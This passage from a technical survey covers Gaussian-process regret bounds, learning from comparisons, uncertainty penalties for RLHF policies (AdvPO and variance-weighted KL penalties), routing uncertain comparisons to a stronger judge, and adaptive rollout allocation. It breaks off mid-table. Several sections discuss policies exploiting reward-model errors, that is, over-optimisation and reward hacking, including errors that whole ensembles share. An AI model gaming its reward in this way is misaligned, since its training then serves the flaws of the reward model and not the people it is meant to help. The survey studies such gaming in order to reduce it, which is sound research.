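The second step is to bound the regret of one round by the width of one interval. The best input's reward is at most its upper bound, which is no higher than the chosen input's upper bound. The chosen input's reward is at least its lower bound. The regret is therefore at most the width of the chosen input's interval, 2β_t s(x_t). In the earlier example with three jokes, the learner used a multiple of two and chose joke 2, whose interval ran from −1.5 to 2.5, so the regret was at most 4.

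Third, add up the widths. A score for an input with variance v provides ½ log(1 + v/σ²) nats, so the learner can't keep choosing inputs with wide intervals without gaining a lot of information, and the total information is at most γ_T. For prior variances of at most 1, this gives

R_T ≤ β_T √(8Tγ_T / log(1 + 1/σ²)).

The constants matter in practice. For a linear reward with ten features, embeddings of length 1, 1,000 candidates, σ² = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, γ_T is about 30 after 1,000 scores, and the bound on the average loss is 2.6. Choosing at random would lose only about 3. After a million scores, the bound is 0.15.

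The first step is harder when the reward is fixed and has bounded norm. The learner chooses inputs based on earlier scores, so a random error in one score affects which scores it collects next. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) explains that the known intervals for this case are wider by a factor of about √γ_T, which raises the regret bound from √(Tγ_T) to γ_T√T. Valko and colleagues had recovered the lower rate in 2013 with a different algorithm, which collects scores in batches and chooses the inputs in each batch without using that batch's scores.

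### How smoothness and dimension change the number of queries

A kernel breaks the reward function into a series of independent patterns, ordered from broad trends to finer detail, each with its own prior variance, called an eigenvalue. Vakili and colleagues split the series after the first M patterns, which behave like a linear model with M features and contribute about M log T to the information gain. The remaining patterns contribute at most T times their total variance. The best M makes the two contributions about equal.

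For a Matérn kernel with smoothness α in D dimensions, the variance left after M patterns shrinks like M^(−2α/D), so the best M is about T^(D/(2α+D)). For the squared-exponential kernel, the variances shrink much faster, so (log T)^D patterns are enough. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) derives such rates of decline for inputs on a sphere.

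The table omits constants and most logarithmic factors, except in the squared-exponential information gain. Its last column applies to methods whose regret grows as √(Tγ_T).

| Kernel | Maximum information gain | Queries for an average regret of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, D features | D log T | D/ε² |
| Squared-exponential | (log T)^(D+1) | 1/ε², times powers of log(1/ε) |
| Matérn | T^(D/(2α+D)) | (1/ε)^(2+D/α) |

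For the Matérn kernel, halving the average regret multiplies the number of queries by 2^(2+D/α):

| Input dimensions | α = 3/2 | α = 5/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 40 | 16 |
| 10 | 406 | 64 |
| 50 | 43 billion | 4.2 million |

Scarlett and colleagues proved in 2017 that every algorithm needs this many queries, up to logarithmic factors, for some reward functions of bounded norm. A real reward function may need far fewer than these worst cases.

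With the squared-exponential kernel, halving the regret takes only about four times as many queries in any dimension when the number of queries T is very large. In ten dimensions, (log T)^11 exceeds T until T reaches about 5 × 10¹⁷, so the formula is not useful for realistic numbers of labels.

Developers can estimate γ_T for their own inputs before collecting any labels, instead of relying on these formulas. Srinivas and colleagues show that repeatedly picking the input with the largest posterior variance achieves at least 63% of the maximum information gain, γ_T. Dividing the information gain from the chosen inputs by 0.63 therefore gives an upper limit on γ_T. If a language model's embeddings lie close to a surface with few dimensions, this limit will be far lower than the number of embedding dimensions suggests.

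### Comparisons need about as many queries as scores

Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, proved that a learner that sees only comparisons can also achieve regret of order √(Tγ_T). They assume that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward has bounded norm. The regret for each comparison is the best option's average probability of beating the two options compared, minus one half. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option grows at the same rate as the number of scores needed.

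A comparison provides at most one bit, but this limit no longer matters once the learner knows the rewards fairly well. Most of a score's decimal places are noise, so by then even a score provides only a small fraction of a bit.

A comparison then works like a noisy measurement of the gap between two rewards. If p is the probability that the first option wins, the equivalent measurement has noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)). This variance is 4 for evenly matched options, 22 for a gap of 3, and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. Comparing close options therefore changes the bound only by a constant factor, which doesn't affect its rate of growth. Using gaps instead of rewards doesn't affect the rate either, because it exactly doubles the kernel's eigenvalues.

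The link function (here the sigmoid) enters the theory through κ, the largest of these noise variances. The best earlier bound, by Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, was of order κ²γ_T√T. For a Matérn kernel with D ≥ 2α, γ_T√T grows at least as fast as T, so that bound gives no guarantee.

Kayal and colleagues remove both extra factors with an algorithm that works in rounds. Of 10,000 comparisons, the first three rounds use 100, 1,000 and about 3,160. Within a round, the algorithm always asks about the pair whose gap is most uncertain, and it measures that uncertainty with a variance formula that doesn't depend on the answers. This keeps the errors in the answers independent of the choice of questions, as in Valko and colleagues' batches, and so avoids the extra √γ_T. At the end of the round, the algorithm discards every option that is very likely to be worse than another remaining option.

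Discarding options also limits the effect of κ. If the first round is long enough, the preference probabilities for every remaining pair lie between 25% and 75%, so the noise variance is below 6 from then on. The original κ affects only how large T must be before the bound applies. That minimum can be very large because the first round contains only √T comparisons. With 100 options, a largest gap of 3 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of more than a billion comparisons.

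In experiments, the algorithm worked with far fewer comparisons. It had lower average regret than Pásztor and colleagues' algorithm on artificial functions, with 300 or 2,000 comparisons, and on a task based on Yelp reviews. The Yelp task had 275 restaurants, each represented by an embedding of 32 numbers. The team simulated the answers from users' star ratings, using estimates for the more than half that were missing.

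The match with scores is also slightly informal, because the lower bound for scores assumes normal noise, whereas Bradley–Terry answers come from Gumbel noise. Mehta and colleagues' guarantee for choosing prompts and responses avoids the link function by assuming that the Borda function itself is well behaved under the kernel.

### One comparison per episode

*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) extends the theory to tasks with many steps. In each of K episodes, the learner runs two policies for H steps from the same starting state. A single bit records which trajectory a person preferred, with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the two total rewards. The learner also sees the states it passes through, so it needs the comparisons only to learn the reward.

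The reward and the probability of moving to each possible next state must both have bounded norm under a known kernel, as functions of the current state and action. The condition on transition probabilities rules out abrupt physical changes, such as a glass falling off a table when a robot pushes it slightly too far.

The algorithm resembles Novoseller and colleagues' posterior sampling, whose proof didn't cover Gaussian processes. It fits the reward to the comparisons and adds a random function, drawn separately for each policy from a Gaussian process. These functions vary most where the trajectories so far have provided little information. A fixed bonus for unfamiliar trajectories would not work, because the learner can't predict which trajectory a policy will produce.

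For a Matérn kernel, let q = 2α/D, where D is now the number of dimensions of a state and action together. Ignoring logarithms, the regret for large K is at most of order

κ H^2.5 K^(1 − q²/(2(1+q)(2+q))).

The exponent of K is always below 1, so average regret approaches zero for every Matérn kernel, but it can do so very slowly. With α = 5/2 and D = 5, the exponent is 11/12, and halving the average regret takes 4,096 times as many episodes. With the same kernel, Kayal and colleagues' bound for comparing single options requires only 16 times as many comparisons. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could close this gap.

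The link constant κ also remains in the bound. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the total rewards of two trajectories of H steps can differ by as much as H, and κ grows roughly as e^H. It is about 22,000 for 10 steps and 485 million for 20. Thumbs-up labels on whole trajectories have the same problem, as "Learning from totals and averages" describes.

### Using the bounds in practice

All these results require a kernel chosen in advance, and those for a fixed reward also require a limit on its norm. Srinivas and colleagues note that a learner can guess the limit and double it when the guess proves too low. A wrong kernel has no equally simple remedy. Fitting the length scale to the same labels, as most applications do, violates the assumptions of the proofs. Errors shared across raters violate them too, because the proofs assume that errors average to zero.

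Even when the assumptions hold, the intervals are often too wide to be useful. For a fixed reward, the first version of Srinivas and colleagues' interval multiplies the standard deviation by more than 300 after 100 rounds, with δ = 0.1 and an information gain of only 1. Their multiplier for rewards drawn at random from the prior is much smaller, between 4.4 and 6.9 in an experiment with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 rounds. Even so, the algorithm did better when they divided this smaller multiplier by √5.

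Kayal and colleagues used a multiplier of 1 on artificial functions and tuned it to 0.1 for the restaurants, where their theorem would require about 9 or more. With narrower intervals, the algorithm stops exploring poor options sooner, but the guarantee no longer applies, so whether the intervals still contain the true reward has to be tested.

A further problem for language models is that embeddings usually change during training, while the proofs add up information under one fixed kernel. If retraining moves the embeddings of two responses closer together, their covariance changes, and the earlier total no longer measures what the learner knows.

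The theory currently extends as far as *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which retrains a neural reward model after every comparison but calculates its uncertainty from the network's gradients at its starting weights. With T comparisons, the policy's loss on the worst prompt shrinks like √(d̃/T), where d̃ is an effective dimension that replaces the information gain. The reward estimate can change freely during training, but the measure of similarity behind the uncertainty is fixed, so the result doesn't cover a deep kernel like the one in *GOLLuM*, which learns its embedding from the labels.

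## Training a policy when the reward is uncertain

The learners in the previous section seek out uncertain options because the next label will correct any mistake. Policy training often runs for thousands of steps without new labels, so a policy that drifts towards an overrated response keeps earning reward for it. The simplest precaution is to reverse the sign in the optimism rule and subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each estimated reward:

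r̃(x) = m(x) − λs(x),

where m(x) is the posterior mean, s(x) is the posterior standard deviation and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to remove a red wine stain. One response suggests cold water and salt, and its estimated reward is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Another suggests an unusual mixture of cleaning products, and its estimated reward is 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Without a penalty, training favours the mixture. Subtracting one standard deviation (λ = 1) changes the rewards to 1.3 and 0.5, so training favours cold water and salt, which is the better outcome if the mixture gives off toxic fumes.

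Suppose the second response instead recommends a new stain remover that works much better than salt but that no rater has seen. Its estimate and standard deviation could be the same as the mixture's, and the penalty would then steer the policy away from the better answer. No value of λ would penalize the mixture more than the stain remover, because the posterior is the same for both.

### How large the penalty should be

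Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty from the usual training objective, which is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. They imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior for a reward with a less favourable distribution, at a cost of β times the divergence between the two. The worst the adversary can do is to lower the reward to

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

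which for a normal posterior is m − s²/2β. When β is very large, this is the posterior mean. As β approaches zero, it approaches the lowest reward that the posterior allows.

With β = 1, the formula gives the two stain responses 1.48 and 0.875. With β = 0.05, a value used in language-model training, the penalty on the unfamiliar response would be 22.5, and it could never outscore the other. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the policy and the adversary only for simplicity and note that the two can differ, so in practice someone still has to choose how cautious the policy should be.

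The normal formula can also penalize a response too heavily when the uncertainty comes from a few separate models. If eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. With β = 0.25, the normal formula gives −3.9, although no model scored the response below −2. The exact expression gives −1.6.

The same paper derives a formula with the opposite sign, m + s²/2β, by treating policy training as Bayesian inference with no adversary. Bayesian reasoning therefore doesn't require pessimism. The reason for a penalty is the risk that optimisation will lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

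*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) provides direct evidence that a penalty can reduce this risk in best-of-n sampling. The penalty was the error of a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, rather than a posterior variance. This error tends to be large for unusual responses. In the experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. When answers were selected by the reward model's score alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem. With the penalty, accuracy with 512 answers was 81.1%.

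However, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model gave 80.3%. On two other benchmarks, this did better than combining the two scores (11.9% against 10.1% on MATH-500, and 22.1% against 11.0% on BIG-Bench Hard). Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding unusual answers, and the reward model helped little or made the results worse.

### One worst case for the whole policy

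Penalising each response separately means assuming the worst about each one, even when those assumptions contradict each other. Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), a method by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this. It uses the last-layer uncertainty from "Scaling kernel uncertainty to neural reward models", where the reward is wᵀφ(x) for an embedding φ(x) and the width of the confidence interval is b√(φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x)). The matrix M summarises the training embeddings, and b scales the width.

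AdvPO searches for the policy that does best under the least favourable single set of weights w within the confidence region

(w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ b²,

where ŵ is the estimate. If z is the average embedding of the policy's responses, its lowest possible average reward is

zᵀŵ − b√(zᵀM⁻¹z).

A penalty on each response would instead subtract the average of the individual widths. That average is at least as large as the width at the average embedding, which AdvPO subtracts, so AdvPO is never more pessimistic than the per-response penalty.

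For example, suppose M is the identity matrix, b = 1, and the second number in an embedding records tone. An informal response has the embedding (1, 1) and a formal one has (1, −1). Each has a width of √2 ≈ 1.41, so penalizing each response separately reduces the average reward by 1.41. A policy that mixes the two equally has an average embedding of (1, 0), so AdvPO subtracts 1. The penalty is smaller because any error in the estimated value of tone affects the two responses by equal and opposite amounts, which cancel in the average.

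AdvPO also compares the policy with a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. It replaces z in the penalty with g, the policy's average embedding minus the references' average embedding. If the references also mix the two tones equally, g and the penalty are both zero. Uncertainty that the policy's responses share with the references cancels, as a prompt's unknown offset does in a comparison of two responses to that prompt.

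The worst-case weights have an exact formula, so training doesn't need a separate search for them. The method changes the reward of a response with embedding φ by

−b φᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

If the policy in the example becomes entirely informal, g is (0, 1). Informal responses then lose 1 point and formal responses gain 1, which pulls the policy back towards the references. The method recalculates g as the policy changes.

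This protects the average reward rather than the reward of each response. g is an average over all prompts, so a policy could become too casual about medicine and too stiff about birthday cards without any penalty if the two changes cancel. The confidence region is also less rigorous than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues chose b by tuning. They found that a large b made training too pessimistic and a small one might exclude the true reward, so they tried four values of b² between 1 and 15.

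*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of the same form that also uses a reference vector. It measures familiarity against the embeddings of the model's responses from before reinforcement learning, rather than those of responses in the preference data.

### Tests of AdvPO

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether their uncertainty measure rises when the reward model goes wrong. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a "gold" reward model labelled comparisons in place of people. It had 13 billion parameters, and the reward model trained on its labels had 7 billion. The team flipped 30% of the labels and removed the usual KL penalty to make over-optimisation as severe as possible. They used two datasets, one of dialogues with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts.

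Under ordinary training with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell. The last-layer uncertainty generally rose as the gap between the two scores grew. On the summaries, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models didn't fix this. With AdvPO, the uncertainty stayed stable and the gold score stayed high.

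In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare the last-layer measure with a Gaussian process built from 2,000 randomly chosen training points. The two gave similar results on the dialogues. On the summaries, the Gaussian process's uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the reward model and the gold model still agreed. They chose the last-layer measure partly for this reason. The comparison may be unfair to the Gaussian process, because a response could resemble many training examples and still be far from the 2,000 in the sample.

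Stopping training requires only a reliable upward trend in the uncertainty, while lowering the reward also requires a correctly scaled penalty. But stopping gives up any improvement still available on prompts where the reward is accurate, and the Gaussian process's false alarm would have ended training on the summaries too soon.

The second evaluation used reward models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 compared each pair of final responses once in each order. When its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table shows AdvPO's wins, ties and losses as percentages of 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts.

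| Opponent | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same uncertainty, separate penalties | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Three-model ensemble, separate penalties | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

Much of the large margin over PPO on the summaries came from the reference responses, which were of high quality for that task. The comparison with PPO using the same references is the best test of what the uncertainty adds, and PPO lost that one by only 55 to 39. If the two policies were equally good, a lead that large in either direction would occur about one time in eight. The lead on the dialogues, taken alone, could also be due to chance, but together the two results suggest a real, moderate benefit.

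The evidence is weaker for the claim that a single worst case works better than separate penalties. AdvPO without references won 17% of its comparisons with the full method on summaries, while separate penalties with the same uncertainty won 30%. On dialogues, AdvPO without references won 30.5% and separate penalties won 24.5%.

Some of AdvPO's advantage may also come from stopping at a better time. For PPO, the team kept the version with the highest estimated reward on validation prompts. For AdvPO, they also required that the uncertainty had not been rising continuously.

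### Staying closer to the starting policy

A KL penalty already limits how far a policy can move, but it doesn't take account of where the reward model is likely to be wrong. Yu and colleagues argue that limits of this kind are too conservative because they treat all unusual responses alike. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, instead make the limit depend on the variance. Their method maximises the average of

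m(y) − β s²(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the starting policy. Raising the probability of a response costs more when its reward is uncertain.

Suppose a policy starts with equal probabilities for two responses. The first has an estimated reward of 2 with variance 4, the second has an estimated reward of 1 with variance 1, and the penalty coefficient β is 1. With an ordinary KL penalty, the best policy chooses the first response 73% of the time. Weighting each response's term in the penalty by its variance reduces this to 33%. Even if the two estimated rewards were equal, the first response would be chosen only 26% of the time. The method therefore also penalizes uncertain responses, because the weighted penalty, unlike a true KL divergence, isn't smallest at the starting policy.

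Banerjee and colleagues describe the best policy as proportional to π₀(y) exp(m(y)/βs²(y)), but this omits a constant that must be subtracted from every reward for the probabilities to sum to one. Without it, adding 10 to every reward would change the policy, even though comparisons can't determine the rewards' overall level.

In a simulation with three responses, training on noisy reward estimates left the policy worse than its starting point 39% of the time. Using the estimates' variances reduced this to 0.15%, but the simulation assumed these variances were known exactly.

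The team also trained 80 policies with each method for several language models. For GPT-2, ten reward models provided the reward and its variance, and a larger model supplied the true reward. The share of GPT-2 policies that did worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 36% to 7% with rewards from Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 48% to 41% with rewards from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The average true reward was statistically the same for both methods in every test.

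The method therefore makes a bad result less likely without making the typical result better. This is useful to someone who can train only one policy, but someone who can train and test several may do just as well with the ordinary method. The setup of the Gemini tests also favoured the method. Gemini gave an interval of scores for each text, the noisy reward was a random number in that interval, and the "true" reward was its midpoint. The errors were therefore unbiased, and the variances described them correctly by design.

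### Asking a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues consult a stronger judge when the reward for a language model's response is uncertain, instead of lowering the reward. A fast preference model estimates the difference in reward between two responses and uses the spectral-normalised Gaussian process described earlier to estimate how uncertain that difference is. Comparisons whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold go to the stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, which is a slower reasoning model.

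The threshold applies only to epistemic uncertainty, so a pair that resembles the training data stays with the fast model even if it looks evenly matched. A better judge can't remove real disagreement among people.

The answers then enter training as advantages. An advantage measures how much better a response is than the other responses to the same prompt. For K responses, it is

Aᵢ = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} (rᵢ − rⱼ).

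Only differences appear in this formula, so the identifiability problem from "Learning from comparisons" doesn't arise.

The judge either picks the better response or declares a tie. A tie counts as a difference of zero, and a win counts as a preference probability of 1 − ε for some small ε. With ε = 0.01, every win counts as a difference of 4.6, however narrow it was. Suppose the fast model rates a response 0.5 better than each of three others, which gives it an advantage of 0.5. If the third comparison goes to the judge, who prefers the other response, the advantage becomes (0.5 + 0.5 − 4.6)/3 = −1.2. A single verdict can outweigh several of the fast model's estimates, so the method depends heavily on the judge being right.

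On two benchmarks of preference prediction, sending the uncertain comparisons to the judge was more accurate than sending the same number at random:

| Benchmark | Share sent | No judge | Random choice | Uncertain comparisons | Judge for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, the system got most of the judge's improvement with fewer than half the calls. However, the judge took longer on uncertain comparisons. When 42.5% of comparisons were sent to the judge, the run took 609 seconds, compared with 541 when they were chosen at random. On RM-Bench, the times at 44.1% were 3,007 and 2,615 seconds. The method still did better than random choice for a given running time. Sending the most uncertain 24.1% of RewardBench comparisons took 540 seconds and reached 90.6%, higher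 than random choice reached in almost the same time.

The gains were smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a policy. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sampled four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates judged by strong language models, with AlpacaEval's adjusted for length. MT-Bench gives an average score out of ten.

| Comparisons sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
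|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Most uncertain 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Most uncertain 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| Most uncertain 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Random 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| Random 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

With about 18% of comparisons routed, choosing them by uncertainty beat choosing them at random by 1.3 points on Arena-Hard. The MT-Bench results are mixed because the best average score from uncertainty routing only tied the score from random routing at its lowest level. With 18.3% of comparisons routed, second-turn scores rose from 6.98 to 7.40, but first-turn scores fell from 8.19 to 7.95.

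Random routing also did worse on Arena-Hard than using no judge in two of three cases, even though the judge is much more accurate than the fast model. Chance differences between training runs could explain this, but they would then be about as large as the gains from choosing by uncertainty. The benchmark results for preference prediction are much stronger evidence.

### Letting uncertainty set the size of a correction

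Uncertainty can also decide how strongly the policy reacts to feedback. In Gaussian Process Coach, which Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019) describe in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, a person watches a simulated machine and occasionally signals that an action should have been larger or smaller. The feedback h is 1 or −1, and the corrected action is

a + h(s_p + s_h + c).

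Here s_p is the standard deviation of a Gaussian process policy that maps states to actions. A second Gaussian process, with standard deviation s_h, predicts the person's corrections from the state and action. The constant c keeps learning from stopping altogether. If s_p = 0.3, s_h = 0.5 and c = 0.02, one correction changes the action by 0.82. After more feedback on similar situations, s_p and s_h might fall to 0.05 and 0.1, and a correction would change the action by only 0.17.

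According to Wout and colleagues, s_h stays high while corrections agree and falls when they alternate. A Gaussian process's variance doesn't depend on the content of the feedback, but the action is one of the inputs, and corrections change the action. Repeated corrections in one direction keep moving the action to values that have had no feedback, while alternating corrections return it to values that have.

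Old actions would also distort the policy, because a Gaussian process would average them with their corrected versions. So when the method receives a correction in a familiar state, it deletes the most similar old data point.

The team compared Gaussian Process Coach with an earlier method, COACH, on three control tasks. With simulated teachers, Gaussian Process Coach was faster at learning to balance a pole on a cart and did better at every error rate tested, up to 20% wrong corrections. With four human teachers, the two methods showed no statistically significant difference on pole balancing or on swinging up a pendulum. Gaussian Process Coach was much better at landing a spacecraft, but mainly because COACH needed hand-designed features that were impractical for such a complex task.

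In a separate test on the cart, uncertainty-based step sizes worked better than a constant step size of 0.4. The uncertainty-based steps averaged about 0.04, so some of the improvement could have come from taking smaller steps. Asking for feedback on uncertain actions also helped in this test, and combining the two methods worked best.

### When caution prevents improvement

A policy can improve only by producing responses that it rarely produced before, and their rewards are often uncertain. If nobody labels these responses, the reward variance stays high and so does the penalty for uncertainty. Penalties therefore work best when the starting policy is already good and mistakes have serious consequences. When labels are available, labeling some promising but uncertain responses lets the policy keep the good ones.

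A penalty also assumes that overestimating a reward is harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that the effect depends on the policy as well as on the error. In their simplest model, training changes a response's logit, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

Common responses therefore gain probability faster than rare ones. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. If the policy initially gives the best response a probability of 1% and the mediocre one 30%, the average reward is −0.44 and the mediocre response's logit grows 26 times as fast as the best one's. The policy can then settle on the mediocre response for a very long time.

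In Shang and colleagues' simulations, wrongly giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 let the policy go straight to the best one. They call such errors beneficial. A wrong reward is usually benign, making little difference, if it is still below the policy's starting average or if the policy almost never produces the response. The longer training lasts, the rarer a response has to be for the guarantee for rare responses to hold. Errors are harmful when they rank a poor response above the best one, which can cause over-optimisation, or when they give a common but poor response a middling reward, which can make training stall on it.

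These results suggest that uncertainty penalties could make stalling worse. A mediocre response that the policy often produces is likely to resemble many labelled examples, so its penalty is small. The best response may be rare and unlike the labelled examples, and a large penalty would then reduce its small advantage.

The proofs cover a policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, but the team found a similar effect when they trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both.

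Shang and colleagues also used the theory to evaluate reward models. Their measure ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, since training would not favour it. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so neither measure reliably identifies the best reward model for training.

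### Confident mistakes

None of these methods helps when the estimated reward is wrong and the stated uncertainty is low. Suppose raters consistently overvalue long answers, so that a padded answer with a true reward of 0 gets an estimate of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A short, accurate answer gets a correct estimate of 0.5, but with a standard deviation of 0.3. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers these estimates to 0.95 and 0.2, which increases the padded answer's lead from 0.5 to 0.75.

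Experiments with ensembles show that such errors occur in practice. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, policies exploited weaknesses that all the members shared.

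Adding more models to an ensemble does not correct an error they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement among judges can reveal errors specific to one judge, but not an error common to all of them. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), growing an ensemble with a shared bias leads to the policy that is best under the biased reward. A Gaussian process that treats raters' shared errors as independent has the same weakness.

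Routing by uncertainty alone also misses these errors, just as Su and colleagues' telephone system missed the failed calls it confidently classified as successes. Random checks would help only if the judge doesn't also prefer padded answers.

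## Allocating rollouts and fitness evaluations

When a computer can check answers, as in school mathematics, training doesn't require human raters. Each reward still takes computing time, because the model has to write a full solution before the checker can mark it. The result is also noisy, since a model that solves a problem half the time may fail on any one attempt. Evolutionary search has a similar problem when each fitness evaluation requires a long simulation. If a kernel can identify similar prompts or candidates, results for some help predict results for others, and the system can run evaluations where they are most useful.

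### Why some rollouts are wasted

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and rewards each one 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The leave-one-out method, RLOO, calculates advantages by comparing each rollout with the others in its group, as in the previous section. If the rollouts are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. With eight rollouts, this happens about 66% of the time for a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time.

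Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, propose a method called VIP, which divides a fixed number of rollouts among the prompts in a batch. It aims to reduce noise in the gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy's weights. Under RLOO, a prompt with n rollouts and a probability p of success contributes a variance of

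4σ_Z² p(1 − p) / (n − 1),

where σ_Z² is the variance in the size of a single rollout's gradient. The factor 4p(1 − p) is the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise.

One more rollout reduces this variance by roughly p(1 − p)/(n − 1)², times a constant. The total variance is lowest when that reduction is equal for all prompts, so n − 1 should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Suppose two prompts have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 and share 18 rollouts. The square roots are 0.5 and 0.3. Setting aside one rollout per prompt leaves 16, which split into 10 and 6, so the prompts get 11 and 7 rollouts. This reduces the total variance by only 6% compared with giving each prompt 9. If the easier prompt had a success probability of 0.99, the best split would be about 14 and 4, and the reduction would be 31%.

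The formula assumes that a rollout's reward is uncorrelated with the size of its gradient. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant correlation in 600 questions with 16 rollouts each. A more basic limitation is that the formula measures noise, not how much the policy learns. In Dr. GRPO, a related method that subtracts the whole group's average reward, a single rollout would have zero advantage and therefore zero variance, but the policy would learn nothing from it. VIP avoids this by requiring at least three rollouts per prompt.

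### Predicting success from similar prompts

VIP has to estimate p before generating any rollouts for the current batch. It places a Gaussian process on a latent function g, with p = σ(g(x)), where x is a 384-dimensional embedding of the prompt. The kernel is squared-exponential, and its length scale is set by a common rule of thumb based on the median distance between prompts.

After each batch, VIP converts the fraction of correct rollouts p̂ into a latent observation ĝ = log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). It first moves fractions of 0 and 1 slightly inwards, because their latent values would be infinite. The prediction for every prompt outside the batch then becomes

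m(x) + kₓᵀK⁻¹(ĝ − m_B),

where K is the kernel matrix of the prompts in the batch and m_B holds their previous predictions. Prompts in the batch simply take their observed ĝ as the new prediction.

Suppose the model solves a geometry problem in 6 of 8 attempts, and a similar problem has a covariance of 0.8 with it. The latent observation is log(6/2) = 1.10. If both predictions started at zero, the prediction for the similar problem rises to 0.88, a 71% chance of success, although the model hasn't attempted it. Sharing results this way matters because training lasted only two passes through the data, and when a prompt first appears, all the evidence about it comes from other prompts.

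VIP adds little computation because the matrix it inverts has only one row and one column for each of the 512 prompts in a batch. The whole method added about 1.1% to training time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Tests of VIP

Nguyen and colleagues trained three models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using an average of 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Pass@32 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 32 attempts.

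With RLOO training, VIP raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's Pass@32 on AIME 2024 from 18.3% to 30.6%, but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's Pass@32 on AIME 2025 from 45% to 34%. Across all 24 comparisons against equal allocation, Pass@32 rose in 20, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 1. Each edition of AIME has only 30 problems, so these two large changes amount to three or four problems each, and the overall pattern is better evidence than any single result.

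VIP also helped a 3-billion-parameter model learn to use a search tool. It raised the share of exactly correct answers on the Bamboogle benchmark from 20% to 23.2% when used with Dr. GRPO, and from 10.4% to 17.6% with RLOO.

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced parts of the method in the setting with the large improvement:

| Allocation | Pass@32, AIME 2024 | Pass@32, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
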